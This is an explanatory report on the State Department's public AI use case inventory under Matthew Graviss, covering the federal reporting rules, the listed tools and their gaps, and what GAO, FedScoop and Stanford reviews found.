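# The US State Department's Public AI Use Case Inventory under Matthew Graviss

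## The reporting rules and Graviss's part in the inventory

The US State Department's AI use case inventory is a public list of how the department uses or plans to use artificial intelligence. Each entry describes one use case, such as sorting news articles by topic. Most federal agencies must publish such a list online every year. The Center for Analytics, the department's data office, was responsible for State's inventory. Matthew Graviss, the department's first Chief Data and AI Officer, ran that office from December 2020 until February 2025, a period that includes the 2022, 2023 and 2024 inventories.

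### What the executive order requires

The inventory requirement began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020. Each agency must prepare an inventory of its current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive use cases of AI" every year (Federal Register, 2020). The Chief Information Officers Council, a body of agencies' technology chiefs, had 60 days to set the criteria and format, and agencies then had 180 days to compile their first inventories. After completing an inventory, an agency had 60 days to share it with other agencies and 120 days to publish it. Agencies must publish only "to the extent practicable", and laws protecting privacy and sensitive law enforcement or national security information take precedence.

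While compiling its list, each agency also had to check its existing AI against the order's nine principles, which include accuracy, transparency and regular monitoring. Within 120 days, it had to plan how to correct or retire any AI that didn't meet them. Each agency had to name a responsible official, who approved those plans.

The order does not cover research and development, AI in defense or national security systems, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. The Defense Department and agencies wholly within the intelligence community are exempt. The order does cover AI that a contractor builds for an agency and AI that is part of a larger system. Nobody can sue under the order to make an agency publish a fuller list. Congress later made the inventories a statutory requirement, according to FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories*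 (2024), so they no longer depend on a president's order alone.

### How the instructions changed

The Council issued its first detailed instructions in 2021 and another version in January 2023, according to govCDOiq's *Guidance for Creating Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases per EO 13960*. The 2023 version kept the exclusions for sensitive uses, national security systems and common commercial products. FedScoop reported that agencies' early lists differed widely in content, format and method of collection. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete entries in the first round.

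In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) the task of instructing agencies. In March 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, required agencies to identify their riskier uses and apply minimum safeguards to them. In August, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) replaced the Council's instructions and set out what an entry had to contain.

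The 2024 definition of AI, which OMB took from a 2018 defense act, has five overlapping parts. It includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, systems that improve with exposure to data, and systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning. In its notes on the definition, OMB excludes robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps set by a person, such as copying form fields. It also excludes any other system that follows only human-written rules, however elaborate. No system is too simple to qualify, so a small statistical model that learned from past records belongs in the inventory. Whether a person supervises a system does not affect whether it counts as AI.

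The same guidance defines a use case as "the specific scenario" in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. The inventory therefore lists applications rather than software products, so one product can have several entries. A planned use counts once the agency has committed money or staff to it or approved a formal plan. Agencies were to include any use they were unsure about.

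OMB excluded AI in national security systems or the intelligence community from the 2024 inventory. It also excluded research and development, unless the AI already influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved route into operations. Agencies could withhold other use cases from the public if disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, for instance under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, but they had to justify the decision, report the case to OMB where possible and publish totals for such cases. They could not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment or because the tool was for internal use only. If only some details were sensitive, agencies had to publish the rest of the entry.

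M-24-10 supplied the risk categories. Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. Safety-impacting AI meets a similar test for human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Because the output must be a "principal" basis for the decision, the definition covers an AI risk score that an official mostly follows, but probably not an AI summary that the official consults among many other papers.

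To limit argument over that word, Young listed purposes that agencies had to presume risky whenever AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. Several relate closely to the State Department's work: risk assessments of people who intend to travel to the United States, migration forecasts, sanctions enforcement, and control of access to government buildings. An agency's Chief AI Officer, who at State was Graviss, could set aside the presumption for a particular system, but only after a documented risk assessment, and could not delegate the decision.

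For every use in either category, agencies had to complete an impact assessment, test the AI in realistic conditions, obtain an independent evaluation, monitor performance and train the operators. Rights-impacting uses also required safeguards such as checks for discrimination, notice to people harmed by a decision and a way to appeal. The inventory entry had to serve as plain-language public notice of the system. Agencies that had not met these terms by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the AI, unless they had an extension or a waiver. The Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) counts more than 1,700 uses across the government. Of these, 227 were rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and 206 of the 227 received extensions.

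OMB changed the rules again in April 2025, after Graviss had left, by replacing M-24-10 with M-25-21, which merged the two risk categories into one, high-impact AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their lists by December 22, 2025 and publish them by January 28, 2026. It also let them remove a retired use after listing it as retired for one year, whereas the 2024 rules had forbidden deletion.

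The rules for reporting ordinary commercial software changed twice, so a department could add or lose entries from one year to the next with no change in what its staff did. The 2020 order and the 2023 instructions excluded such software. A draft of the 2024 guidance had a similar exclusion for routine office tools, but FedScoop found that OMB had removed it from the final version and instead asked agencies to mark entries that relied solely on off-the-shelf or free products. In 2025 OMB named 20 everyday uses, including drafting documents, summarizing reports, curating news and searching agency information, that an agency could report once, collectively, unless they were high-impact.

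### Graviss and his office

Sources disagree about when Graviss arrived. His official biography, the CDO Council's *Matthew Graviss*, gives his start date as December 2020. Two reports from the time are consistent with this: FedScoop's *State Department names new chief data officer* reports that the department hired him the month before announcing it in January, and MeriTalk's *State Department Appoints Matthew Graviss as First Chief Data Officer* dates the announcement to January 4. A later MeriTalk article, *State Dept's Chief Data AI Officer Steps Down*, gives his start date as January 2020, which is almost certainly a year too early. Graviss announced his departure on Sunday, February 9, 2025, according to Hannigan (2025), *Matthew Graviss Steps Down From State Department CDO Post*. A department spokesperson confirmed that he had left and identified Amy Ritualo as his acting successor,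 according to FedScoop's *State Department's top data and AI official departs*.

Graviss, an engineer by training, had spent 13 years at the Department of Homeland Security, most recently as the first chief data officer of its immigration services agency, when State hired him as its chief data officer. According to MeriTalk, he added the AI title after Executive Order 14110 directed agencies to name chief AI officers. If so, he did it quickly, since he was already using the title when he appeared before the Senate in mid-November 2023.

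Graviss headed the Center for Analytics, which the State Department credited with coordinating the collection for the first inventory. On a web page that was online in March 2023, the department named Joel Nantais, the Chief Data Scientist, who also worked in the center, as its Responsible AI Official under Executive Order 13960. The department described the list there as a way to provide "transparency" about its early use of AI and to showcase the "innovative and important work" of its bureaus.

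Graviss gave his fullest public account of the department's safeguards to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on November 15, 2023. In *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer (CDAO)*, Graviss (2023) said the department was putting "the ethical and responsible deployment of AI" first to gain AI's benefits and manage its risks. Over the previous year, he said, it had published its first AI policy, set up a toolkit for responsible AI, named a Responsible AI Official and updated its inventory. As an example of human review, he described a model that helps declassify diplomatic cables by marking some for release and some to stay secret, and sending others to a person. In his written testimony, he did not give the share sent to a person, and he mentioned the inventory in only one clause.

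Graviss returned to these themes in June 2024 at a staff event with the Secretary of State, where he named transparency, accountability and respect for human rights as the values that AI at State had to match (Blinken, 2024, *A Conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) at State*). He added that every employee was responsible for avoiding bias. That August, he described "guardrails" and ethics testing to Nextgov/FCW, and argued that one person should hold both the data and the AI posts because "good AI rides on good data".

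Graviss took a much looser approach to adoption. According to FedScoop's summary of his remarks on a panel with Blinken, he wanted to give people secure tools and let the best uses emerge. At the June event he said that every embassy has somebody who can play the guitar, though it isn't in any job description, and that AI skills were turning up in the same way. This may well be a sensible way to spread a technology, but it makes an inventory harder to compile, because the people who invent new uses are scattered across the world and may not think of what they do as a "use case."

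### The compliance plan of September 2024

M-24-10 obliged every agency to publish a plan for following it. State's is dated September 23, 2024 and names Graviss as its preparer. Graviss (2024), in *Department of State Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, sets out the yearly procedure in this order:

1. The Center for Analytics sends out a data call, a request to the whole department for details of AI in use or in preparation. It holds information sessions and office hours to help staff respond.
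2. The Chief Data and AI Officer validates and verifies each entry with the use case's owner, the person or team answerable for it.
3. Department leaders receive the draft inventory for clearance.
4. The Chief Data and AI Officer posts the public version on the department's website.

Uses exempt from individual listing go through the same data call. The Center tells their owners that the department will report only totals, and officials confirm during the leadership review that each exclusion is justified. The department's rulebook, the Foreign Affairs Manual, requires a review every year.

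The department also uses the data call to check for risk. Owners of potentially rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses "will be required" to get Graviss's approval beforehand and to certify each year that they follow the minimum practices. Under the rules, if Graviss or the AI Steering Committee, which draws members from across the department's bureaus, finds a use non-compliant, its owner must end it. To restart it, the owner must write a compliance plan under the Center's supervision.

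Much of the plan, however, describes work still to come. Ten weeks before the December 1 deadline for having the safeguards in place, the department was still developing its internal guidance on managing risky AI. It already required a person to review everything that generative AI produced, whoever the audience. Graviss does not say how many offices answered a data call, how many entries his staff corrected or rejected, or whether he ever ordered a use to end. It is also unclear when the department established the steering committee. The plan gives 2024, but Graviss had told the Senate in November 2023 that the committee already existed.

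The procedure also had a weakness that better record-keeping would not fix, because the Center for Analytics both built AI tools and checked the list of them. Graviss testified that the Center had received more than 350 requests for support in three years and had worked on projects with over 48 bureaus and offices, so for some entries it was verifying descriptions of products it had helped to make. The plan provides for independent review by the Responsible AI Official, the steering committee or evaluators in the bureaus. But the Responsible AI Official worked in the Center, at least when the department published its first inventory, and the Center co-chaired the committee.

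The inventory's completeness depended mainly on owners reporting their use cases. The Center and the department's technology bureau had to approve every AI product before anyone could use it, so they should have had a list to compare with the replies. The plan does not mention such a comparison.

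## What the department listed

The copy of the State Department's *AI Inventory* that the Internet Archive saved on December 28, 2024, has 28 entries. Each consists of a bureau's abbreviation, a name and a short summary. The page gives no year.

The archived page, which lists 28 uses, is most likely the 2023 inventory minus entries that the department later deleted. FedScoop's *State Department shutters AI-based project that aimed to forecast violence and COVID-19* put the public list at "nearly 40" in 2023. The department removed nine entries in spring 2024, according to FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory*, and adding those to the 28 gives 37. Two uses that FedScoop had found listed twice also appear only once on the archived page, as expected after the deletions.

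The page is almost certainly not the 2024 inventory, despite the date of the copy. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) already included State's submission on December 17 and later listed 51 State entries. Graviss had also named a different web address for the final list. However, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counts 31 State entries for 2023, three more than the page has, and it is unclear why.

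Ten bureaus and offices contributed to the inventory. The office of the Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy and Public Affairs, abbreviated "R", has nine entries, several of them from the Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign disinformation. The Bureau of Administration has five. The management office that housed Graviss's Center for Analytics has one, although the Center worked on projects across the department, many of which may have been ordinary data analysis.

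The department did not group the entries. By purpose, they divide roughly as follows:

| Purpose | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media and public diplomacy | 10 | Sentiment scoring, topic sorting, deepfake detection |
| Administration | 8 | Procurement, payroll, help desks |
| Cables and other documents | 5 | Extracting names, finding spending directives |
| Conflict and country analysis | 4 | Forecasts, satellite damage assessment |
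| Language teaching | 1 | Finding foreign-language texts of suitable difficulty |

### Cables and other documents

Cables are the department's formal written messages. Staff produced an average of 6,300 a day in 2023, according to *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology. The department built several AI functions into SMART, the system staff use to write and send cables. These functions extract names and keywords, score a cable's tone and suggest recipients.

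To extract names, a model uses the surrounding words to label each word as part of the name of a person, place or organization, or as none of these. In "Jordan flew to Amman," it has to determine whether Jordan is a person. The recipient suggestions probably have more practical effect, because they influence who reads a cable. They rely on past cables, so they could again omit an office that earlier authors habitually left out.

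Another tool searches the annual appropriations bill for earmarks and directives, which are Congress's instructions on how to spend foreign assistance. Staff previously did this entirely by hand. The most useful measure of this kind of search is recall, the share of real directives that the tool finds. If a bill has 200 directives and the tool finds 190, recall is 95 percent, but the tool misses ten legal instructions. False alarms matter less, since a person can quickly discard them. The entry has no recall figure and does not indicate whether anyone still reads the whole bill.

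The Bureau of Political-Military Affairs has a similar tool that pulls country names and agreement dates from long PDF files. The management office's single entry is for software that searches cables for gaps and trends in crisis training. Both go back at least to the first inventory, since ACT-IAC (2022), a group that brings together government and industry technology staff, catalogued the Political-Military tool and a cable-analysis tool from the management office in October 2022.

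### SentiBERTIQ

SentiBERTIQ, a Global Engagement Center tool, has one of the most detailed entries on the page. It estimates the sentiment of a text, usually whether its tone is positive, negative or neutral. The Center started with a multilingual version of BERT, a language model that represents each word according to its context. It then trained the model further on 2.2 million tweets labeled for sentiment, in English, Spanish, Arabic, and traditional and simplified Chinese.

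Tools of this type generally work in four steps:

1. The software splits a text into words and parts of words.
2. The model converts each piece into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence.
3. A final layer turns those numbers into a score for each possible sentiment.
4. The software records the sentiment with the highest score.

During training, the software compares its answers with the labels and adjusts the model to reduce errors. SentiBERTIQ then produces a spreadsheet with a sentiment and a "confidence interval" for each text, and a user reviews the results.

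The entry lists the tool's owner, the type of model, how much data went into it, which languages the data covered and what the tool produces. This is more detail than most of the other entries give, but not enough to judge whether the tool works.

The largest gap is accuracy, particularly by language. The department published neither an overall figure nor a breakdown, and did not state how many of the 2.2 million tweets were in each language. An overall figure alone could hide poor accuracy in one language. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 percent of the texts are in English and the model gets 90 percent of them right, while the other 20 percent are in Arabic and it gets 60 percent of those right. Its overall accuracy is 84 percent, but an analyst studying Arabic posts would get wrong results four times in ten.

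The entry also omits who labeled the tweets and what they were told to look for. This matters because a tweet's tone can differ from the opinion it expresses. A tweet mourning the victims of an attack on an American embassy is negative in tone but sympathetic to the United States. A model trained on tweets may also do worse on newspaper articles, and the entry refers only to "each text document."

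A reader also can't tell from the entry whether the tool was a trial or in daily use, whose posts it analyzed, or what the Center did with the results. A sentiment score in a background briefing affects nobody directly, but it could matter a great deal if officials used it to choose which accounts to investigate. Nothing in the entry suggests that they did, or rules it out.

### Other media analysis

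TOPIQ, from the same Center, sorts texts by subject with a method called latent Dirichlet allocation. The method treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities:

P(word in document) = sum over all topics of P(word in topic) × P(topic in document)

If "vaccine" makes up 5 percent of the words in topic A and 0.1 percent in topic B, its expected share of a document that is 70 percent topic A and 30 percent topic B is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 3.5 percent. The software works backward from the words to find the topics and mixtures that best explain them. An analyst has to choose the number of topics in advance. The software produces only lists of words, so the analyst also has to interpret each topic. Different choices can lead to different accounts of the same articles.

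The Text Similarity tool looks for texts that are identical or nearly so, which can help analysts find one message spreading through many outlets. It represents each text as a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so a long text doesn't score highly just for being long. With word counts, the result ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same words in the same proportions.

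"The embassy denied the report" and "The embassy confirmed the report" contradict each other but score as close matches. Counting *the*, *embassy*, *denied*, *confirmed* and *report* in that order gives A = (2, 1, 1, 0, 1) and B = (2, 1, 0, 1, 1). The top of the fraction is 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 6. Each vector has length √7, so the bottom is 7, and the similarity is 6/7, or about 0.86. The department did not publish the score at which its tool groups texts, or say whether the tool uses word counts or a more sophisticated representation. Analysts review the groups, which should catch some of these mistakes.

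Louvain community detection works on networks of accounts instead of texts. It starts by treating each account as its own community, then moves accounts between communities whenever this increases the number of links inside communities relative to what chance would produce. It then merges each community into a single point and repeats the process. The result shows which accounts are closely connected but not whether they are coordinating, since a group of friends and a propaganda network can look much the same.

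The deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as real or synthetic. Its summary mentions fakes made with generative adversarial networks, in which one model makes images and another is trained to spot them. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the tool was aimed at profile pictures on foreign accounts spreading disinformation. Documents in FedScoop's *How the Global Engagement Center hopes to fight deepfakes abroad* show that the Center had not found significant use of deepfakes. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher, told FedScoop that the Center's work suited its time but was now "more or less obsolete," partly because newer image generators no longer make the same errors. In December 2024, the page still listed the detector with no warning that it might be outdated.

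One entry describes GPATools and GPAIX as software packages for "data wrangling, visualization, and analysis" that save users many hours. ACT-IAC's 2022 catalogue calls them "AI-enabled," but neither description explains what the AI does.

### Forecasts and satellite images

The Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations was developing models that used public political, social and economic data to forecast wars between states, mass mobilization and mass killings. Some used decision trees, which split cases by a series of questions, such as whether a country's economy shrank the previous year. Others used neural networks or clustering.

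Mass killings are rare, which makes forecasts of them hard to judge. If they begin in two of every 100 countries in a given year, a model that always predicts "no" is 98 percent accurate even though it misses every outbreak. A reader would therefore need to know how many real outbreaks the models predicted and how many of their warnings were false. The entry includes neither figure, partly because the work was unfinished.

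The bureau also had two satellite programs. One scans commercial images daily for signs of burning, using near-infrared light, which healthy plants reflect much more strongly than burned ground does. A sudden drop in reflected light may mean a fire, but it could equally be a farmer clearing a field, and the image alone can't show who started a fire. The other program assesses damage to buildings in Ukraine, including hospitals, schools and crop storage, to document war crimes. Neither entry mentions human checks, although a false finding could seriously damage a war crimes case.

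A fourth tool, from the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, uses k-means clustering to sort countries into tiers. The software assigns each country to the nearest of several group centers, recalculates the centers, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This groups countries with similar data but does not rank them, so somebody has to decide which group is the top tier. The department did not publish what the tiers are for, which is a serious omission if a country's tier affects how the United States treats it.

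### Administration

The administrative entries are easier to understand and mostly less consequential. One model reads the free text of purchase requests and predicts what type of product or service the office is buying. Chatbots answer simple help-desk questions. Another planned model would look for unusual activity in the supply system that might indicate fraud. A false alarm could lead to an investigation of an innocent employee, so its entry probably deserved a fuller description.

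The payroll tool uses AI only to read values from the form for a within-grade increase, a routine pay raise. Software that follows fixed steps then checks the values against existing reports and prepares a file for approval.

The list also includes entries that probably aren't AI under the 2024 definition. One bot enters about 300 contract awards a week into a federal database, and its summary describes only automated data entry. Apptio, a billing product, can project future costs with "several available formulas." If people wrote those formulas, the 2024 rules would exclude Apptio. The 28 entries may therefore overstate the department's use of AI in some areas, even if they understate it in others.

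Readers can judge an entry's status only from its wording. Three entries describe plans, and two describe tools still in development. Most of the rest appear to describe finished tools, though these may not have any users.

### The 2024 entries and the question of translation

The 2024 inventory form addressed some of these gaps. Agencies had to assign each use to a topic area and a stage of development, from "initiated" to "retired," according to GAO. In OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which combines the agencies' public lists, none of State's 51 uses counts as rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

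That may be correct. Most of the tools on the older page help staff read or sort material and do not decide anything about individuals, and the Interior Department also reported no such uses among its 180. But the total covers only public entries, so it does not rule out risky AI among the uses the State Department was allowed to withhold.

GAO identified 18 of the 51 uses, up from one in 2023, as generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. Only three generative uses across all 11 agencies GAO examined came under "diplomacy and trade," so at least 15 of State's 18 must have been in other categories. Internal support is the most likely, since it accounted for 61 percent of generative uses across the agencies.

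Nothing listed on the archived page translates text, though translation was already an established use by then. SentiBERTIQ scores foreign-language texts without translating them, and the language school's tool only finds and grades them for teaching. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told staff in June 2024 that diplomats could use AI to translate and synthesize news in hundreds of languages, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Blinken spotlights role of AI in diplomacy* (2024). In the September 2024 compliance plan, Graviss mentions internal guidance on translation.

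The exclusion for common commercial products, still in force in 2023, may explain this, since many translation tools are such products. In 2024 a translation tool was more likely to need an entry. The totals from OMB and GAO do not show whether State listed one, but the individual rows of OMB's file would. The Data Rescue Project's *Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) preserves a copy of that file.

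### Tools described elsewhere

Officials often talked about the department's AI in speeches and interviews, and their remarks offer a rough check on the list. The list clearly includes the satellite work in Ukraine, which Graviss gave as an example to the Senate in November 2023. It does not include two of his other examples, an analysis of votes at the United Nations and a model of other countries' climate proposals built for the COP27 negotiations. But he presented them as examples of "data analytics and AI," so they may have been conventional statistics.

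The omission of the declassification model is the hardest to explain. The Center for Analytics trained it on human reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it against their decisions about cables from 1997, according to an account published by the American Historical Association. The model scores each cable from 0 to 1. According to State Department slides, a score near 0 means the cable is probably safe to declassify, and a score near 1 means it probably has to stay secret.

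Graviss told the Senate that the model was more than 97 percent accurate in testing and more than 60 percent faster than manual review alone, including the time for human oversight. Because the test compared the model with earlier reviewers, the accuracy figure measures agreement with them, including any mistakes they made. It also combines two very different errors, releasing a secret and withholding a harmless cable. Both figures depend on how many difficult cables go to people. If the model decides only the easy ones, its accuracy rises and the time savings shrink.

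This model is probably missing because it handles classified cables, so the department may have treated it as part of a national security system, which the rules exempt. If so, the public could hear about the model in a Senate hearing but not find it in the inventory. Timing doesn't explain the omission, because the test results were available in January 2023 and by November Graviss was describing a system in use. One entry covers models that label archived records to help with "discovery and review," including "classification," but in machine learning that word usually means sorting into categories rather than assigning a secrecy level. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) presents work on AI for declassification and public records requests, and the inventory has no entry for handling such requests either.

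StateChat, the department's internal chatbot, is missing from the 2023 inventory because it came later. Testing began with 150 people and expanded to 8,000 over five months, ExecutiveGov reports, and a survey in August and September 2025 came after a year of full deployment. That puts the full launch around late summer 2024, in time for the 2024 inventory. By June 2026, StateChat had more than 62,000 users.

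The same may be true of Northstar, a media-monitoring tool that the department's 2026 AI playbook lists beside StateChat. In June 2024, Blinken described what was probably the same tool as part of a worldwide media-monitoring project (The Washington Times, 2024). But the department was using AI to summarize media before it had its own secure systems. Graviss told Nextgov/FCW that he and the chief information officer had started with public tools and public data. An early version could therefore have existed in 2023 and been exempt as a commercial product, or been too informal for anybody to report. The archived page also doesn't list an AI research assistant that the department has described for its annual reports.

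StateChat also shows that an accurate entry can quickly go out of date. In June 2025, the department told staff that it would use the chatbot to help choose members of Foreign Service promotion boards, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job panels* (2025). Under OMB's definition, this is a new use case for an existing product. A 2024 entry describing a general writing and translation assistant would have been correct when submitted, but employees could not have learned from it that the chatbot would help choose board members.

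## What reviews of single inventories found

The State Department sent OMB its first inventory, a list of 71 use cases, for fiscal year 2022. The closest outside check of that list is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of 23 large civilian agencies. The auditors found three faults in the list but concluded that the department had met every procedural requirement that applied to it. FedScoop and researchers at Stanford University also reviewed agencies' inventories but found less about State.

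### The audit of the first inventory

The auditors worked from the lists that agencies had submitted to OMB, which included entries that the public did not see. They compared each list with the Chief Information Officers Council's 2021 instructions. For every use, an agency had to provide:

- its name and the office responsible
- a contact person
- a summary of up to 200 words
- its stage of development
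- whether to withhold it from the public

The auditors also tested the data electronically for blanks, duplicates and obvious errors, and questioned officials who knew the data.

Twenty agencies reported a total of 1,241 uses. GAO found faults in 15 of the lists, including State's, which was the fifth longest. The five agencies with complete entries had no more than six uses each.

State left out some of the required information and, for the stage of development, gave answers that were not on the form. The form had four options: planned, or in production for less than six months, less than a year, or more than a year. None clearly fit a tool in testing, which partly explains why agencies wrote their own answers. Across all agencies, 151 entries had such an answer, for example "exploratory", and another 346 had no stage at all. The missing stages are harder to excuse, because without them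 OMB could not tell whether a tool was in use.

State also listed research projects, which the executive order excludes. It was one of nine agencies that did so, and together they listed 277. GAO does not say how many were State's. Department officials explained that they had expected the projects to move from research into use.

That explanation has some merit. When the Department of Veterans Affairs objected to a similar criticism, GAO acknowledged that the Council's instructions allowed agencies to list research they had deployed or planned to deploy, and dropped the finding. State did not make this argument in its written reply, and expecting to use a tool is a weaker commitment than planning to use it. Even so, listing a research project too early harms public knowledge less than leaving out a tool in use.

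State told GAO that it had removed 15 of the 71 entries because they were not AI. That leaves at most 56 AI uses, and fewer that belonged on the list if some of those were research projects. GAO found the same error at only one other department, Homeland Security, but it counted only entries that agencies had themselves reclassified, so an agency that never rechecked its list would look better on this point than one that did. State's recheck probably missed some entries, since the page archived in December 2024 still included a bot that only enters data.

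### How many of the 71 were public

GAO's data table lists 10 of State's 71 AI uses (14 percent) as public, compared with 888 of 1,241 (72 percent) for all agencies together.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because GAO counted a use as public only if the agency had explicitly marked it as releasable. If an agency left the question blank, GAO grouped the use with those the agency wanted to withhold. The other 61 State entries may therefore include secret uses, uses with the question left blank, research projects and some of the 15 that were not AI.

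The marks were also a poor guide to what agencies published. The Energy Department had marked none of its 117 uses as releasable, yet *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) found 45 on its public list. The Interior Department had marked 43 and published 65, while the Commerce Department had marked 266 and published 49. State's own public list had nearly 40 entries in 2023, by FedScoop's count. State had expressly cleared only 10 entries when it sent its list to OMB, but this does not show that it hid the other 61.

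### Procedural credit and Recommendation 23

State did better than most agencies on procedure and was one of ten that met all the requirements that applied to them. State's only requirements were to prepare an inventory, publish it, name a Responsible AI Official, and write a plan for updating the inventory and for correcting or retiring AI that did not comply with the order. Eight agencies had no plan for updates. GAO warns in a note that these results cover only whether an agency had made an inventory, not whether it was complete or accurate.

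GAO made 35 recommendations. The 23rd is that the Secretary of State ensure the department adds all required information to its inventory and takes steps to make the data follow the instructions. GAO made the same recommendation to 14 other agencies.

The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation. It said it was "committed to updating the AI inventory to include all required information" and would align its published inventory with the order and the Council's guidance. It also proposed rewording the recommendation to refer to the guidance and to "ongoing compliance" with the order, and to omit the phrase about required information. GAO considered the two versions very similar in meaning and kept its own to match what it had told other agencies.

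The department promised more than it had to when it said it would align the published inventory, because the auditors had based their criticism on the submission to OMB. Keeping that promise under the Council's 2023 instructions would have added several details to the public page, including each use's stage, start date, contact and developer, and whether the use was consistent with the order. The page archived in December 2024, more than a year after the draft audit, has no fields for any of these details.

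The department may have decided to wait for the new format. In August 2024, it told GAO it intended to update the inventory in line with OMB's 2024 guidance, but gave no completion date. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in April 2026.

This open status is weak evidence against State. GAO had recorded nothing new from the department since August 2024, and the matching recommendations to the other 14 agencies were also open. The auditors had found remaining gaps in the 2023 inventories of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, but they reported no such check of State's. The 2024 inventory used a longer form and may well have fixed much of what they criticized.

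### The public list in August 2023

Four months before the audit came out, FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem* compared the public inventories of more than 20 large agencies. It cited State and the Social Security Administration as agencies that gave only the name of each use, a summary and the office responsible. The Commerce Department listed contacts for its uses, and the US Agency for International Development gave start dates and noted which uses were contracted work.

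If an entry lists a contact and a start date, a journalist or an employee can ask how accurate the tool is and see whether it is new. State had to collect contacts and stages for OMB anyway, so publishing them for its non-sensitive uses would have taken little extra work.

FedScoop also asked agencies whether their uses were consistent with the principles in the executive order. Three agencies said none of their uses were inconsistent. A State spokesperson said the department had a "rigorous review process" and would adjust or retire uses where necessary, but did not identify any use that needed either. The public list had no field for compliance or for changes that followed a review, so readers could not use it to check the department's claim.

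John Davisson, an attorney at the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, told FedScoop that the public needed to know "the full universe of AI use cases" in operation. He criticized the government as a whole and did not single out State.

### What the Stanford researchers found

Lawrence, Cui and Ho first published their findings in December 2022, in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). On inventories, they mainly asked whether agencies had published them. In late 2022, they looked for each inventory at the web address the Council had recommended, through a general web search, on the agency's own site and on AI.gov, the government's AI website.

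Lawrence and colleagues examined 220 agencies and sub-agencies and found that 168 had no inventory of their own and no entries in a parent agency's. But of 22 large agencies subject to a 1990 law on financial management, 17 had either published an inventory or stated that they had no uses. State was almost certainly one of the 17, because the study's other results suggest that the other five were the Education and Treasury departments, the General Services Administration, the Small Business Administration and the Office of Personnel Management.

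Lawrence and colleagues name State as one of 36 agencies that had not published an "Agency AI Plan". These plans came from a 2019 executive order and dealt with how agencies would regulate AI in the private sector. They were separate from the inventory and from the compliance plan that Graviss prepared in 2024. The White House had not published a list of the agencies that needed a plan, so the researchers estimated one and acknowledged that it might be too long. State told GAO that it had no authority to regulate AI, and GAO treated the requirement as not applicable, so the missing plan is probably not a failure on State's part.

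A later study, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), examines the 2024 compliance plans. Of the 24 agencies subject to the 1990 law, including State, 19 posted their plans by the deadline and the other five within several weeks. State's plan must therefore have been online by October 20, 2024, when the researchers stopped collecting data.

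The study's other results describe agencies in general but help show how State compared. Stanford HAI found that 37 of 42 plans mentioned an internal body for governing AI, as State's did with its steering committee. Only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI. State had at least one such safeguard, its human review rule. Graviss's double role was also typical, since 89 percent of publicly named chief AI officers held another senior post. These results don't show whether State's inventory was accurate, because a department can publish a good plan on time and still compile a poor inventory.

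### Finding uses that nobody reported

The auditors' method worked well for finding blanks, wrong answers and entries that broke the rules. It could not reveal a tool that no office had reported, because a missing entry has no fields to check. Questioning officials helps only if they know about the tool. NASA told GAO that it relied on its AI practitioners "to report faithfully on their activities", and State relied on its use case owners in much the same way.

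Two other agencies show how much this method can miss. The Department of Housing and Urban Development said it had no AI uses, and GAO recorded none, but FedScoop pointed to a 2020 report that described a prototype chatbot there. The Social Security Administration was one of the five agencies whose entries were complete, but Lawrence and colleagues found that its list left out an anti-fraud system for which the agency had already published a privacy assessment.

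Both discoveries depended on outside knowledge, which also revealed a more important gap at Homeland Security. Lawrence and colleagues did not find the customs agency's facial recognition system for travelers in the department's inventory, even though the agency had published six privacy assessments of the system and built a public website about the technology.

None of these reviewers identified a missing use at State. This is only weak evidence that its list was complete, because they had little to compare it with. The Stanford researchers used a 2019 survey to find agencies that were already using AI, and the 23 large agencies they took from it did not include State. FedScoop named missing uses at several agencies but criticized State only for its thin entries.

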